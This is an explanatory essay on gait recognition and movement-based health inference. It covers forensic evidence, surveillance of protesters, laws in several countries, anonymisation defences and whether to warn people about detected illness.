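British criminal courts have heard gait evidence since 2000. An expert usually watches footage of the offender and of the suspect, notes features such as a turned-out foot or uneven arm swing, and judges how well the two match. In *Otway v R* (2011), the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that this work was too undeveloped for use in court. According to LCCSA's *R v Priyankrai Savalia* (2011), a witness who isn't a gait expert but has spent substantial time studying the footage can also identify a defendant from a combination of features that includes build and gait.

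Gait evidence may support only a weak conclusion, as it did in a murder trial in Northern Ireland. The prosecution's expert, Nadia Asgeirsdottir, used a spreadsheet called the Sheffield Features of Gait Tool to record what she saw in each video, such as whether a feature was slight or marked and whether it appeared on most steps. She concluded that the comparison gave "limited support", the lowest level on her scale, to the claim that both videos showed the defendant.

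The defence relied on a 2017 guide for courts from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The guide described the scientific evidence for forensic gait analysis as "extremely limited". According to the guide, there was no evidence that gait was unique within the limits of the measurements used, no credible database of how common each feature was, and no verified error rate. There was even less evidence for using video to rule a suspect out.

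The judge still let the jury hear the expert. His reasons in *The Queen v Raymond O'Neill* (Scoffield, 2022) included the courts' earlier acceptance of such evidence, a new code of practice and the lack of an opposing expert. He also warned the jury about the method's limits. The ruling establishes that a jury may consider this kind of opinion, but it doesn't show how often such opinions are right.

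The best available test suggests that experts make many mistakes. *Critical review of the use and scientific basis of forensic gait analysis* (van Mastrigt, Celie and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which experienced analysts had to decide which of five clips, if any, showed a particular walker. They were right in 71% of cases, and did worse when the camera angles differed. Measuring joint angles doesn't solve the problem, because the angles typically differ between people by 2 to 8 degrees, while even laboratory equipment is accurate only to about 5 degrees and CCTV is probably much worse.

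Without knowing how common a feature is, an expert can't calculate how strongly a match counts against a suspect. Suppose the suspect always turns out one foot, as 10% of other people do. Seeing this in the footage is then ten times as likely if the suspect is the person filmed as if someone else is. This number, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds based on the other evidence:

- If the suspect is one of 1,000 equally likely people, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%.
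- If the other evidence makes guilt as likely as innocence, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

Illness can complicate the calculation by causing several gait features at once. Suppose 10% of people turn out a foot and 10% take uneven steps. If the two were unrelated, 1% of people would do both, and a match on both would have a likelihood ratio of 100. But a bad hip might cause both. If 8% of people did both, the ratio would be only 12.5. Van Mastrigt and colleagues describe a database of 28 features in 1,007 British pedestrians, but say that researchers still need to study how the features are related.

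These findings apply to human analysts, not to software. In 2018, van Mastrigt and colleagues knew of no criminal case that had used fully automated gait recognition.

### Masks and protest

Gait is visible from distances at which a camera can't make out a face, and a mask doesn't hide it. Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues list both as advantages over face recognition in *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*. Police could use gait to identify a masked robber, but they could also use it to identify masked protesters, some of whom cover their faces because they fear losing their jobs or being punished by the state.

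Police could identify a masked protester without years of gait data. Suppose Anna wears a mask at a march and takes it off at a railway station an hour later. Software could track her from camera to camera by her build, clothes and walk, and police could then use face recognition to identify her at the station. Anna would be easier to track if she had an unusual limp, so people with visible disabilities might lose more of the protection that a mask gives.

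No confirmed case exists of police using automated gait recognition to name a masked protester, but police have used face recognition against demonstrators. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated a man's rights to privacy and free expression by using face recognition to find and arrest him after a peaceful solo protest. The same reasoning should apply to gait recognition. Delhi's police are planning AI-equipped riot vans and a network of face recognition cameras (McConvey, 2026, *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*). They could plausibly add gait recognition to that network, though the reported plan doesn't include it.

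### The case for and against police use

The case for gait recognition is strongest after a serious crime, when police have footage of the offender that doesn't show their face. Searching footage from 80 cameras by hand takes time, and recordings may be deleted before officers reach them. A ranked list of possible matches can give officers a lead even if the match is too weak for a conviction, and they can look for other evidence before arresting anyone.

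One objection is that a weak match can influence how officers see the other evidence. Once software has flagged Ben as a match, they may notice similarities between his walk and the offender's and overlook the differences. In the Northern Ireland case, the forensic analyst Ivan Birch, who had written an earlier report, declined to analyse the footage again because his first conclusion might bias him.

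Another objection is that a system must record everyone else to search for a suspect. Human Rights Watch criticised the Chinese systems for gathering data without people's knowledge or consent, ITPro reported. The strength of this objection depends partly on how long police keep the data. Gait recognition works best on recent footage, such as when police search last week's recordings for a violent attacker. Keeping everyone's gait features permanently mainly adds the ability to recognise people years later, which no public test has shown to be reliable. It also leaves a record that someone could later analyse for illness.

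### How close public cameras have come to inferring health

Some of the people who develop police gait recognition have also considered medical uses. *Research on Standardization of Security of Gait Recognition Data* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists early diagnosis of disease and analysing the behaviour of people involved with drugs as typical uses of gait data. Some of its authors work for Chinese police departments, and others work for Watrix, which is also linked to Ren and colleagues' depression study. This suggests that Watrix has relevant expertise, but it doesn't show that any police force looks for depression or drug use in how people walk.

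Public bodies have used cameras to make simpler inferences about health or disability. In a trial at Willesden Green station from 2022 to 2023, Transport for London used software to detect people who had fallen and people in wheelchairs, among other things, according to documents *Wired* reported on in 2024. One aim was to help staff assist passengers. Detecting a wheelchair reveals something about a person's health, but inferring an undiagnosed disease from an ordinary walk is a very different task.

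During the Covid-19 pandemic, many airports and stations used infrared cameras to look for fever. The cameras measured skin temperature rather than movement, for an openly medical purpose. Crowds can complicate even this seemingly simple measurement, and the US Food and Drug Administration advised measuring one person at a time.

### Vladimir Putin's right arm

Governments have long tried to assess the health of foreign leaders, who rarely publish full medical records. Putin's walk has attracted attention because his right arm hardly swings.

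Brenda Connors, a movement analyst at the US Naval War College, suggested in *The Atlantic* in 2005 that Vladimir Putin might have had a stroke before birth. In a 2008 study for a Pentagon research office, which *USA Today* obtained in 2015, she concluded from video of his movements that he had Asperger's syndrome, a form of autism. She acknowledged that this couldn't be proved without a brain scan. The Pentagon said the work had never reached the defence secretary.

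In *"Gunslinger's gait"* (Araújo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2015), published in the *BMJ*'s light-hearted Christmas issue, neurologists suspected that weapons training, not Parkinson's disease, explained Putin's reduced arm swing. They saw no other signs of the disease in videos of him, and they found the same pattern in four other Russian officials, including Dmitry Medvedev. They also cited a KGB manual that taught agents to keep the right hand, which held the weapon, close to the chest while moving.

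That explanation is plausible but unproven. Several colleagues share the pattern, which makes a shared habit more likely than a shared disease, but Medvedev had no career in the KGB. The researchers also didn't examine any of the men. In 2022 CIA director William Burns dismissed rumours that Putin was seriously ill and said he appeared "entirely too healthy", but didn't mention his arm.

No public evidence has confirmed any of these explanations. The analysts had years of good footage of a man whose identity they knew, and they still couldn't agree on what one obvious sign meant. Software analysing a few seconds of footage of a stranger would have much less information.

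### Watching people who claim disability benefits

Investigators who film benefit claimants usually check whether the claimants can move better than they say, as insurers do in injury disputes. The US Social Security Administration has units that work with local police to investigate suspicious disability claims, sometimes by filming people. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions can also authorise covert surveillance.

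Evidence about movement has exposed some false claims. In 2024 an English court jailed a woman with multiple sclerosis after she admitted exaggerating her mobility problems to obtain about £20,000. She had taken part in more than 70 running races. The evidence disproved what she had said about the effects of her illness, but she did have the disease.

Police can also give benefits officials footage they recorded for another reason. In 2018 Lancashire Police confirmed to the Disability News Service that it had given the department information and video about disabled people at anti-fracking protests. The implication was that people active enough to protest might not be as disabled as they claimed. There is no public finding that those protesters had claimed dishonestly. This is a documented example of a state using protest footage to question someone's disability, although the judgement was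 made by people rather than software.

### Government plans for wearable data

Governments also want data from watches and fitness trackers, mainly for research and health care. In 2020 Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, asked people to donate such data, and more than 500,000 did. The institute used their resting heart rates and step counts to estimate how common fever was in each region. Regional estimates can be useful even if they can't show whether a particular donor is ill.

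In May 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced a data platform for autism research that would combine insurance claims, medical records and data from wearables. Critics feared a national register of autistic people, but the government denied it was creating one. The plan was to study the causes of autism and did not involve diagnosing people from their movements.

The European Health Data Space, an EU law from 2025, will let approved researchers and public bodies use several kinds of health data, including from wellness apps, mostly from 2029. They will have to work in secure systems, and people will be able to opt out. The law bans using the data to make decisions that harm individuals, such as refusing them insurance. This addresses the main risk, that an agency could later use data pooled for research to make decisions about the people in it.

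### China's rules

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats biometric and health information as sensitive. A company needs a specific purpose and a real need to process such information, and if it relies on consent, it must get that consent separately. Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places only where public security requires them, and they must be clearly signposted. Their operators can't use the images for anything else unless each person separately consents. Without that consent, a shopping centre couldn't lawfully search its security footage for signs of Parkinson's and sell the results to an insurer.

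The police have much more freedom, because state bodies can process personal information without consent to perform their legal duties, and needn't notify people if that would obstruct those duties. They must stay within their legal powers and do only what is necessary, but "public security" is a broad purpose. Police could argue that it covers looking for signs of drug use, though diagnosing Parkinson's early would be much harder to justify.

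China also has a national standard for gait data, which Digital Policy Alert says took effect in May 2023. Li and colleagues helped develop it because, they write, organisations were collecting gait data indiscriminately and misusing it. The standard calls for informed consent, encryption and prompt, irreversible deletion. However, it is a recommended standard, so organisations don't automatically break the law by ignoring it.

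Under the standard, diagnosis and the analysis of drug users' behaviour are "non-identification" uses, and organisations collecting gait data for them shouldn't link it to people's identities. That would protect participants in a medical study more than people under police supervision, whose identities the police already know. China's 2025 rules on face recognition are stricter than the general law in several respects, but they apply only to faces.

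### What wider use would require

A state could try to use phone data to check whether people claiming disability benefits are as disabled as they say. Britain's Personal Independence Payment depends partly on how far a person can walk safely, repeatedly and in a reasonable time on most days. A year of phone data could show more about that than one secretly filmed walk. But phones measure slow and assisted walking badly, and they don't record pain or how long a person needs to recover. Officials would also need legal authority to demand the data. Consent would be a weak legal basis for collecting it if people feared losing their income by refusing.

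A camera at airport border control would usually be filming a traveller for the first time, so there would be no earlier walk for comparison. Heavy luggage and a long flight would also affect the result. Most people flagged for a rare disease would be healthy, as in the earlier screening example. Some countries, including Australia, refuse certain visas because of expected health costs, but they rely on medical examinations that applicants know about. The International Health Regulations generally require travellers' informed consent before a medical examination, with exceptions for serious public health risks. A secret gait test for Parkinson's would fit poorly with those rules, since the disease isn't contagious.

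**Conscription.** An army can usually order recruits to have a medical examination, so it has little need to infer their health from camera footage. It might instead want to check whether someone with a medical exemption walks normally at home. That would require identifying the person reliably over months and distinguishing a false claim from an illness that varies. Moscow's military commissar said in 2023 that the city would use surveillance cameras to locate conscripts, which involves identifying people, not assessing their health. In the EU, the GDPR doesn't cover some national security activities, so limits on such uses might have to come from national law and human rights courts.

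**Detention.** A prison would offer the best technical conditions for inferring health from gait. Prison staff know who each prisoner is, and cameras film prisoners in the same corridors every day, so each person's walk could be compared with earlier footage of them. The prison also holds medical records that could be used as labels to train a model. A law might allow this as part of the prison's duty to care for detainees, who can't freely consent to it. Early detection could get a sick prisoner to a doctor sooner, but officials could also use a normal-looking walk to dismiss a complaint of pain.

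## What protects people, and what would be lost by preventing the inference?

Researchers have not yet shown that any technical protection stops both identification and health inference while leaving a recording useful. Some methods make people much harder to recognise, but few studies check whether signs of illness remain. Daily step counts alone rarely identify anyone, but still carry information about health. Rules on how organisations use movement data can cover recordings they already hold, but violations are hard to detect. Preventing the inference altogether would also rule out possible benefits, such as warning people before a fall or finding volunteers for drug trials.

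### Which parts of a walk identify someone?

Blurring faces leaves gait intact, and so does replacing video with lidar or a depth camera. Protection against gait recognition has to change the movement or outline of the body. In *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, Hanisch and colleagues tested which information would have to be removed to prevent recognition. They took motion-capture recordings of 57 young adults, with 20 strides from each, removed part of the data and retrained a recogniser on the rest.

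| What the recogniser received | People correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Legs only | 100% |
| Everything except the legs | 97% |
| The first pose of each stride | 94% |
| The average pose of each stride | 91% |
| All markers, with their positions coarsely rounded | 77% |
| Head only | Under 60% |

Cutting each stride from 100 poses to 10 did not stop the recogniser either. The parts of a body are connected, so the legs reveal much of what the hips are doing, and software can often reconstruct a missing marker from its neighbours. Removing two kinds of information at once worked better. For example, accuracy fell to 45% when the researchers removed each marker's overall path and averaged what was left. But the 22 people who rated the altered walks did not find those without the overall path at all natural.

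The percentages are probably higher than they would be in daily life, because the group was small and the data did not include repeat visits. The redundancy is still a problem for protecting people by deleting one feature.

### Attackers who adapt

A protection can look perfect if the attacker doesn't know about it. Suppose software cuts every photograph into tiles and always shuffles them the same way. A face recogniser trained on normal photographs would fail, but one trained on shuffled photographs could learn the arrangement.

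*A False Sense of Privacy* (Hanisch, Todt and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in gait protection, using recordings of the same 57 walkers. A recogniser trained on unaltered walks did no better than chance against any of the methods the researchers tried. When trained on altered walks, it could identify people despite most of the methods, and only very heavy random noise kept it close to chance. The researchers did not measure how useful the recordings remained, but noise that strong would probably also hide a limp.

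Many studies still use the easier test, in which attackers are unaware of the protection. In their review of headset privacy, Ibragimov and colleagues found 50 papers on defences, of which 26 tested only unaware attackers and five tested both aware and unaware ones. Forty-two of the papers tried to prevent recognition, but only six tried to protect information about health.

### Hiding the name but keeping the diagnosis

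A hospital that shares gait recordings for research wants to hide who the patients are without hiding what is wrong with them. This is difficult because the same irregularities in a patient's walk can reveal both. Software that evens out the left and right steps may remove a feature that identifies the patient, but it also removes the limp.

Suppose the hospital shares three measurements, such as walking speed, arm swing and the difference between left and right steps, for each of 200 patients. If each measurement has ten equally common levels and the three are unrelated, there are 1,000 equally likely combinations, and about 82% of patients (0.999<sup>199</sup>) would have one that nobody else in the group shares. With only three levels per measurement, there are 27 combinations and almost nobody would be unique, but a patient could get considerably worse without moving to another level.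 In either case, an attacker would need a named record with similar measurements to identify anyone.

In *GaitProtector*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict directly. Their software alters a silhouette video so that gait-recognition systems match it less closely to the real walker and more closely to a chosen second person. A video-generating model keeps the altered outline plausible. They compared this software with a cruder method that distorts the edge of the outline.

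| Silhouettes | Identification accuracy | Scoliosis classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| GaitProtector | 20.0% | 74.2% |
| Distorted edges | 5.0% | 59.3% |

The identification figures are averages for three recognisers, whose accuracy with GaitProtector ranged from 13.3% to 31.7%. The cruder method hid identity better but destroyed most of the medical information. About 53% of the walks in the full scoliosis test set were positive, so always answering "positive" would do almost as well as the classifier did on the distorted outlines.

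An accuracy of 74.2% is a loss for a clinic, but it would still expose a person who wanted to hide their scoliosis. Duan and colleagues did not retrain the recognisers on protected videos, so an attacker who did might identify more people. Protecting a 30-frame clip took about three minutes on a powerful graphics processor, which is acceptable for a research dataset but far too slow for live cameras.

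GaitProtector could also shift the risk to somebody else, since recognisers matched 47.5% of the altered walks to a second person chosen as the target. Duan and colleagues recommend using consenting or artificial targets. Otherwise, a person could appear to have been somewhere they never went, or have someone else's limp added to their record.

People can still be identified by their gait when a video method replaces their whole appearance but keeps their poses. *StablePrivacy* (2026), which does this, cut identification by the gait recogniser GaitBase only from 24.7% to 13.0%, without the recogniser being retrained. According to the paper, any method that preserves pose still reveals gait.

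### Masking a headset user's movements

Headsets pose a harder technical problem because the protection has to work while the person is moving. An earlier defence, MetaGuard, adds random errors to features such as height and arm span. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that a recogniser trained on MetaGuard's output identified 96.3% of 1,000 Beat Saber players, compared with 96.5% without any protection. The recogniser used features that MetaGuard left unchanged, such as the angle of the hands.

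Their replacement, deep motion masking, separates what a player does from how that player does it:

1. One network learns to tell whether two recordings show the same level of the game, whoever is playing.
2. Another learns to tell whether two recordings come from the same player, whatever the level.
3. A third alters the movements until they still match the level but no longer match the player. It uses 32 random numbers, chosen afresh for each session, to create a false identity.
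4. A fourth removes some of the unwanted jitter this produces.

Masking adds less than a millisecond of delay. Three recognisers, whether trained on normal or masked recordings, identified fewer than 4% of the players. The 182 people who judged replays, most of them experienced players, noticed the masking only slightly more often than they wrongly suspected unaltered replays. But masking changed the distance between a player's cut and the centre of the block by about 6.5 centimetres on average. That hardly matters to friends watching an avatar, but it could be dangerous in remote surgery.

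The attackers in this test were also limited because they trained on masked recordings from only one session, in which each player had a single false identity. Someone with a player's unmasked recordings could run them through the software many times and train on all the results. Nair and colleagues did not test this attack.

They did not test health inference either. They argue that an observer can't attach personal traits to someone whose identity is hidden. This is reasonable for a stranger who sees only an avatar, but not for a games company that knows the account holder's name. The software is trained to preserve actions but not to remove a tremor. The headset also records the original movements, so the only methods that work against the device's maker are those that protect people before the sensor records them, for example by changing how they walk. Only three of the 50 defence papers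 in Ibragimov and colleagues' review tried this.

### Recording less

Making data coarser prevents identification more reliably than it prevents health inference. Na and colleagues identified almost nobody from daily activity totals without also using personal facts such as age and income, but Munich Re found that daily step counts helped to predict mortality.

Taking fewer readings per second protects people much less than reporting only daily totals. A sensor needs slightly more than two readings per cycle to capture a repeating movement. Someone walking at 120 steps a minute takes two steps a second, and a typical Parkinson's tremor has four to six cycles a second, so a phone that takes 60 readings a second can easily record both. Hiding the true rate of such a tremor would require a limit of roughly 8 to 12 readings a second, which would also spoil many motion-controlled games.

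Current limits are far higher than that:

- **Android:** Apps without a special permission can take at most 200 readings a second, according to a copy of Android's source code published by e Foundation. The limit covers accelerometers, gyroscopes and magnetic field sensors. Another copy, from AICP, shows that an app built for Android 12 or later gets an error if it asks for more without the permission while running in debug mode, which developers use for testing. Android grants the special permission at installation without asking the user. It does ask before an app can use the step counter, and it stops apps in the background from reading the accelerometer continuously.
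- **iOS:** Apps must explain why they want pedometer data, recorded motion or fall detection, which Apple's *device sensors* labels "health data". The phone shows this explanation when it first asks for permission, according to Apple's *Gyroscope and accelerometer*. Live accelerometer readings are not on that list, and in 2019 apps could take them without asking. Apple's *getting raw accelerometer events* puts the maximum rate at usually 100 a second or more.
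- **Web browsers:** Websites get about 60 readings a second. Safari on the iPhone asks the user first, while Chrome on Android allows access by default and offers a setting to block it.

None of these rates would have stopped Koffman and colleagues, who identified wrist-sensor wearers from 80 readings a second. A permission request can prevent both identification and health inference if the user refuses. If the user agrees, the app gets the readings, and the phone has no way to check whether the app uses them to count steps or look for illness. Apple's *getting processed device motion data* describes a narrower rule for its headset, where an app can read device motion only while it has an immersive scene open. That limits background recording but not what the app does during a game.

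Deleting data quickly makes it harder to compare people with their own past. An insurer that could keep only a week of step counts could not tell whether a customer had slowed down over five years. It could still compare that week with other people's, as the UK Biobank models do. A deletion rule also has to cover embeddings and scores. Otherwise a company could delete the accelerometer trace but keep the "mobility score" calculated from it.

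### What else does an age check reveal?

Another way to limit data is to analyse it on the phone and send out only the answer. Gharib, Cascone and Zizi (2026), in *A-GE*, describe a system from the company Aerendir that does this. It uses a few seconds of someone's tiny movements while they hold a phone to estimate whether they are old enough to use a service. At a minimum age of 16, the best of several set-ups was right 93.8% of the time, and accuracy hardly changed between 60 and 500 readings a second.

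The designers then tested what else a six-second sample could reveal. One model estimated age with an average error of 8.5 years. Another classified gender correctly 72.6% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.81. About 64% of the participants were male, so always guessing "male" would have been right equally often if the test group had the same mix. Attempts to infer handedness did little better than chance.

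This example is useful because the designers looked for unwanted inferences and published the results. But they did not report whether two samples from one person could be linked, or whether a sample could reveal an illness. Both tests would be especially relevant here. Gharib and colleagues suspect that the system picks up involuntary movements, including the slight tremor that everyone has. Some diseases alter tremor, so A-GE's readings could plausibly contain signs of them, though nobody has shown that they do.

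Processing on the phone protects people only if the software does what its maker promises. A website with access to the motion sensor could run the age check and also send the raw readings to its own server.

### Rules on collection and rules on use

Rules on collection govern who may record movement or obtain the recordings, while rules on use govern what the holders may do with them, for example by banning employers from looking for disease. The two kinds of rule fail in different situations.

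| Situation | Rule on collection | Rule on use |
|---|---|---|
| An app wants to start recording | Can stop it | Allows it, but limits what follows |
| A company already holds ten years of step data | Too late, unless the rule also requires deletion | Still applies |
| A company analyses its data in secret | Prevents this if there is no data | Regulators may never find out |
| A thief has a copy | Prevents this if there is no data | Very hard to enforce |

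Better models make the second row more important. A law passed in 2027 that required consent for new accelerometer recordings would not cover those already in storage, even if a new model could detect Parkinson's from them. A ban on using movement data to set insurance prices would cover both old and new recordings.

Some existing rules combine the two approaches. Washington's health data law treats inferring health data as collecting it, so a company needs a legal basis to calculate a disease score from data it already has. Regulators can also act against models built from people's data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures, along with some of the pictures.

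A ban on use that covered only "inferring a disease" would still let an insurer charge people more for a low step count, which may be an early sign of Parkinson's. A ban on using movement data in pricing would prevent this, but it would also end discounts that some customers like. Purpose limits have a similar weakness when the stated purpose is broad. "Improving safety" could cover both redesigning a warehouse shelf and tracking one worker's worsening back problem.

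Audits can make such rules easier to enforce. An inspector could look for diagnoses in a company's training data, since most disease models need labelled examples from patients. To check an insurer, they could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in step counts and compare the quoted prices. Neither method would reliably catch a company that bought a finished disease model and secretly ran it on its own computers.

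### What early detection could offer

The benefits are clearest for falls, which the World Health Organization estimates kill 684,000 people a year worldwide. In a 2019 Cochrane review, Sherrington and colleagues found that exercise programmes reduced the rate of falls among older people living at home by 23%. A phone that detected a decline in someone's walking could suggest such a programme before the first fall, at almost no extra cost. Researchers still have to show that these warnings lead enough people to exercise.

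Scoliosis is another good candidate, because a camera could screen children without X-rays or undressing. Treatment can also help. In a 2013 trial by Weinstein and colleagues, 72% of adolescents who wore a brace avoided a severe curve, compared with 48% of those who did not. But the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence in 2018 to say whether screening children without symptoms does more good than harm.

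For Parkinson's, the strongest argument for allowing the inference is that it could help research. So many of the relevant brain cells have died by the time of diagnosis that a drug meant to protect them may need to be given earlier. It is hard to test such a drug without a way to find people who have the disease but haven't been diagnosed.

Suppose a trial needs 200 people with prodromal Parkinson's, and 0.34% of the population qualifies, as in the UK Biobank data. Without preselection, doctors would have to examine about 59,000 people. With a movement test that has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, they would examine about 7,500, but about 74,000 people would first have to share their movement data. The test would still be wrong about most of the people it flagged, but volunteers would learn this before enrolling and have a proper examination. Even a weak signal could help researchers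 find patients in this way, although insurers can use the same signal to avoid expensive customers.

Sensors could also make trials smaller. To detect a difference δ between two groups when individual results have a standard deviation of σ, researchers need roughly 16σ²/δ² people per group. In an invented example, a drug preserves 2 cm/s of walking speed. If people's speeds have a standard deviation of 8 cm/s, each group needs 256 people. If researchers instead measure each person's change from their own earlier speed, and these changes have a standard deviation of 4.2 cm/s, each group needs 71. Real patients also decline at different rates, which would raise the number needed.

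None of these benefits requires secrecy, because people can choose to take part. A ban on incidental inference could therefore preserve most of the benefits. But volunteers are often healthier and better off than average, so a system based on consent might miss the people who see doctors least. Supporters of wider screening see this as a reason to analyse data that already exists. Opponents reply that people who distrust institutions have the most to lose if an insurer or employer gets the results.

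### Should anyone tell the person?

Suppose a fitness company notices that Anna's step patterns resemble those of people who later developed Parkinson's. She never asked for a health check. The case for telling her is that the information might matter greatly to her and sending a short message takes little effort. She could see a doctor, make financial plans or join a trial. Keeping quiet seems especially hard to defend if the company uses the result itself, for example to decide which advertisements she sees.

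The case against starts with the likelihood of error. In the earlier screening example, the company would alarm about 25 healthy people for every person with the disease. If telling an ill person brings a benefit B, and telling a healthy person causes a harm H, warning everyone who is flagged does more good than harm only if:

B / H > (1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value

When the predictive value is 3.9%, flagging people does more good than harm only if the benefit to each ill person flagged is more than about 25 times the harm to each healthy one. When the value is 81%, as with the Apple Watch's blood pressure alert for people over 60, the benefit only has to be more than about a quarter of the harm.

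The ratio helps explain why a fall warning is easier to justify than a Parkinson's warning. An unnecessary fall warning might lead someone to do some balance exercises, which are probably good for them anyway, while a false Parkinson's warning could mean months of worrying and waiting for a specialist. An accurate early warning of Parkinson's also brings less benefit than it would for a disease that treatment can slow, because current drugs can relieve Parkinson's symptoms but have not been shown to slow its progress. A drug that did so could make the warning easier to justify even if the test didn't improve.

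The calculation leaves out what people want. Under the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, everyone has a right to know what information has been collected about their health, but a wish not to know should also be respected. Many people have that wish. When no treatment could slow Huntington's disease, fewer than a fifth of those at risk in most countries studied chose to take the genetic test for it. Some declined so that they could keep living normally.

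The right not to know is weaker when other people are in danger. If a model detected seizures in a bus driver, the passengers would also have an interest in the result. The right is also hard to apply once a model has produced a result. A company can't ask Anna whether she wants to hear about a possible illness without revealing that it may have found one. It would have to ask every user in advance, and separately for different kinds of result, since someone might want to know about a risk of falling but not about an untreatable brain disease.

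It would be reasonable for apps and watches to look for illness only in people who have agreed to it, and to warn them only about findings that a doctor can check and that they can act on. The warning could say that their walking has changed and suggest an appointment, without naming a disease the data can't establish. People who declined warnings could still ask for their data, and under the GDPR the company would generally have to give them any score it held.

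This approach doesn't work for cameras in public places, because their operators can't ask passers-by in advance. A general duty to warn could even reduce privacy. A shopping centre that counts visitors who limp, without knowing who they are, would have to identify them to contact them.
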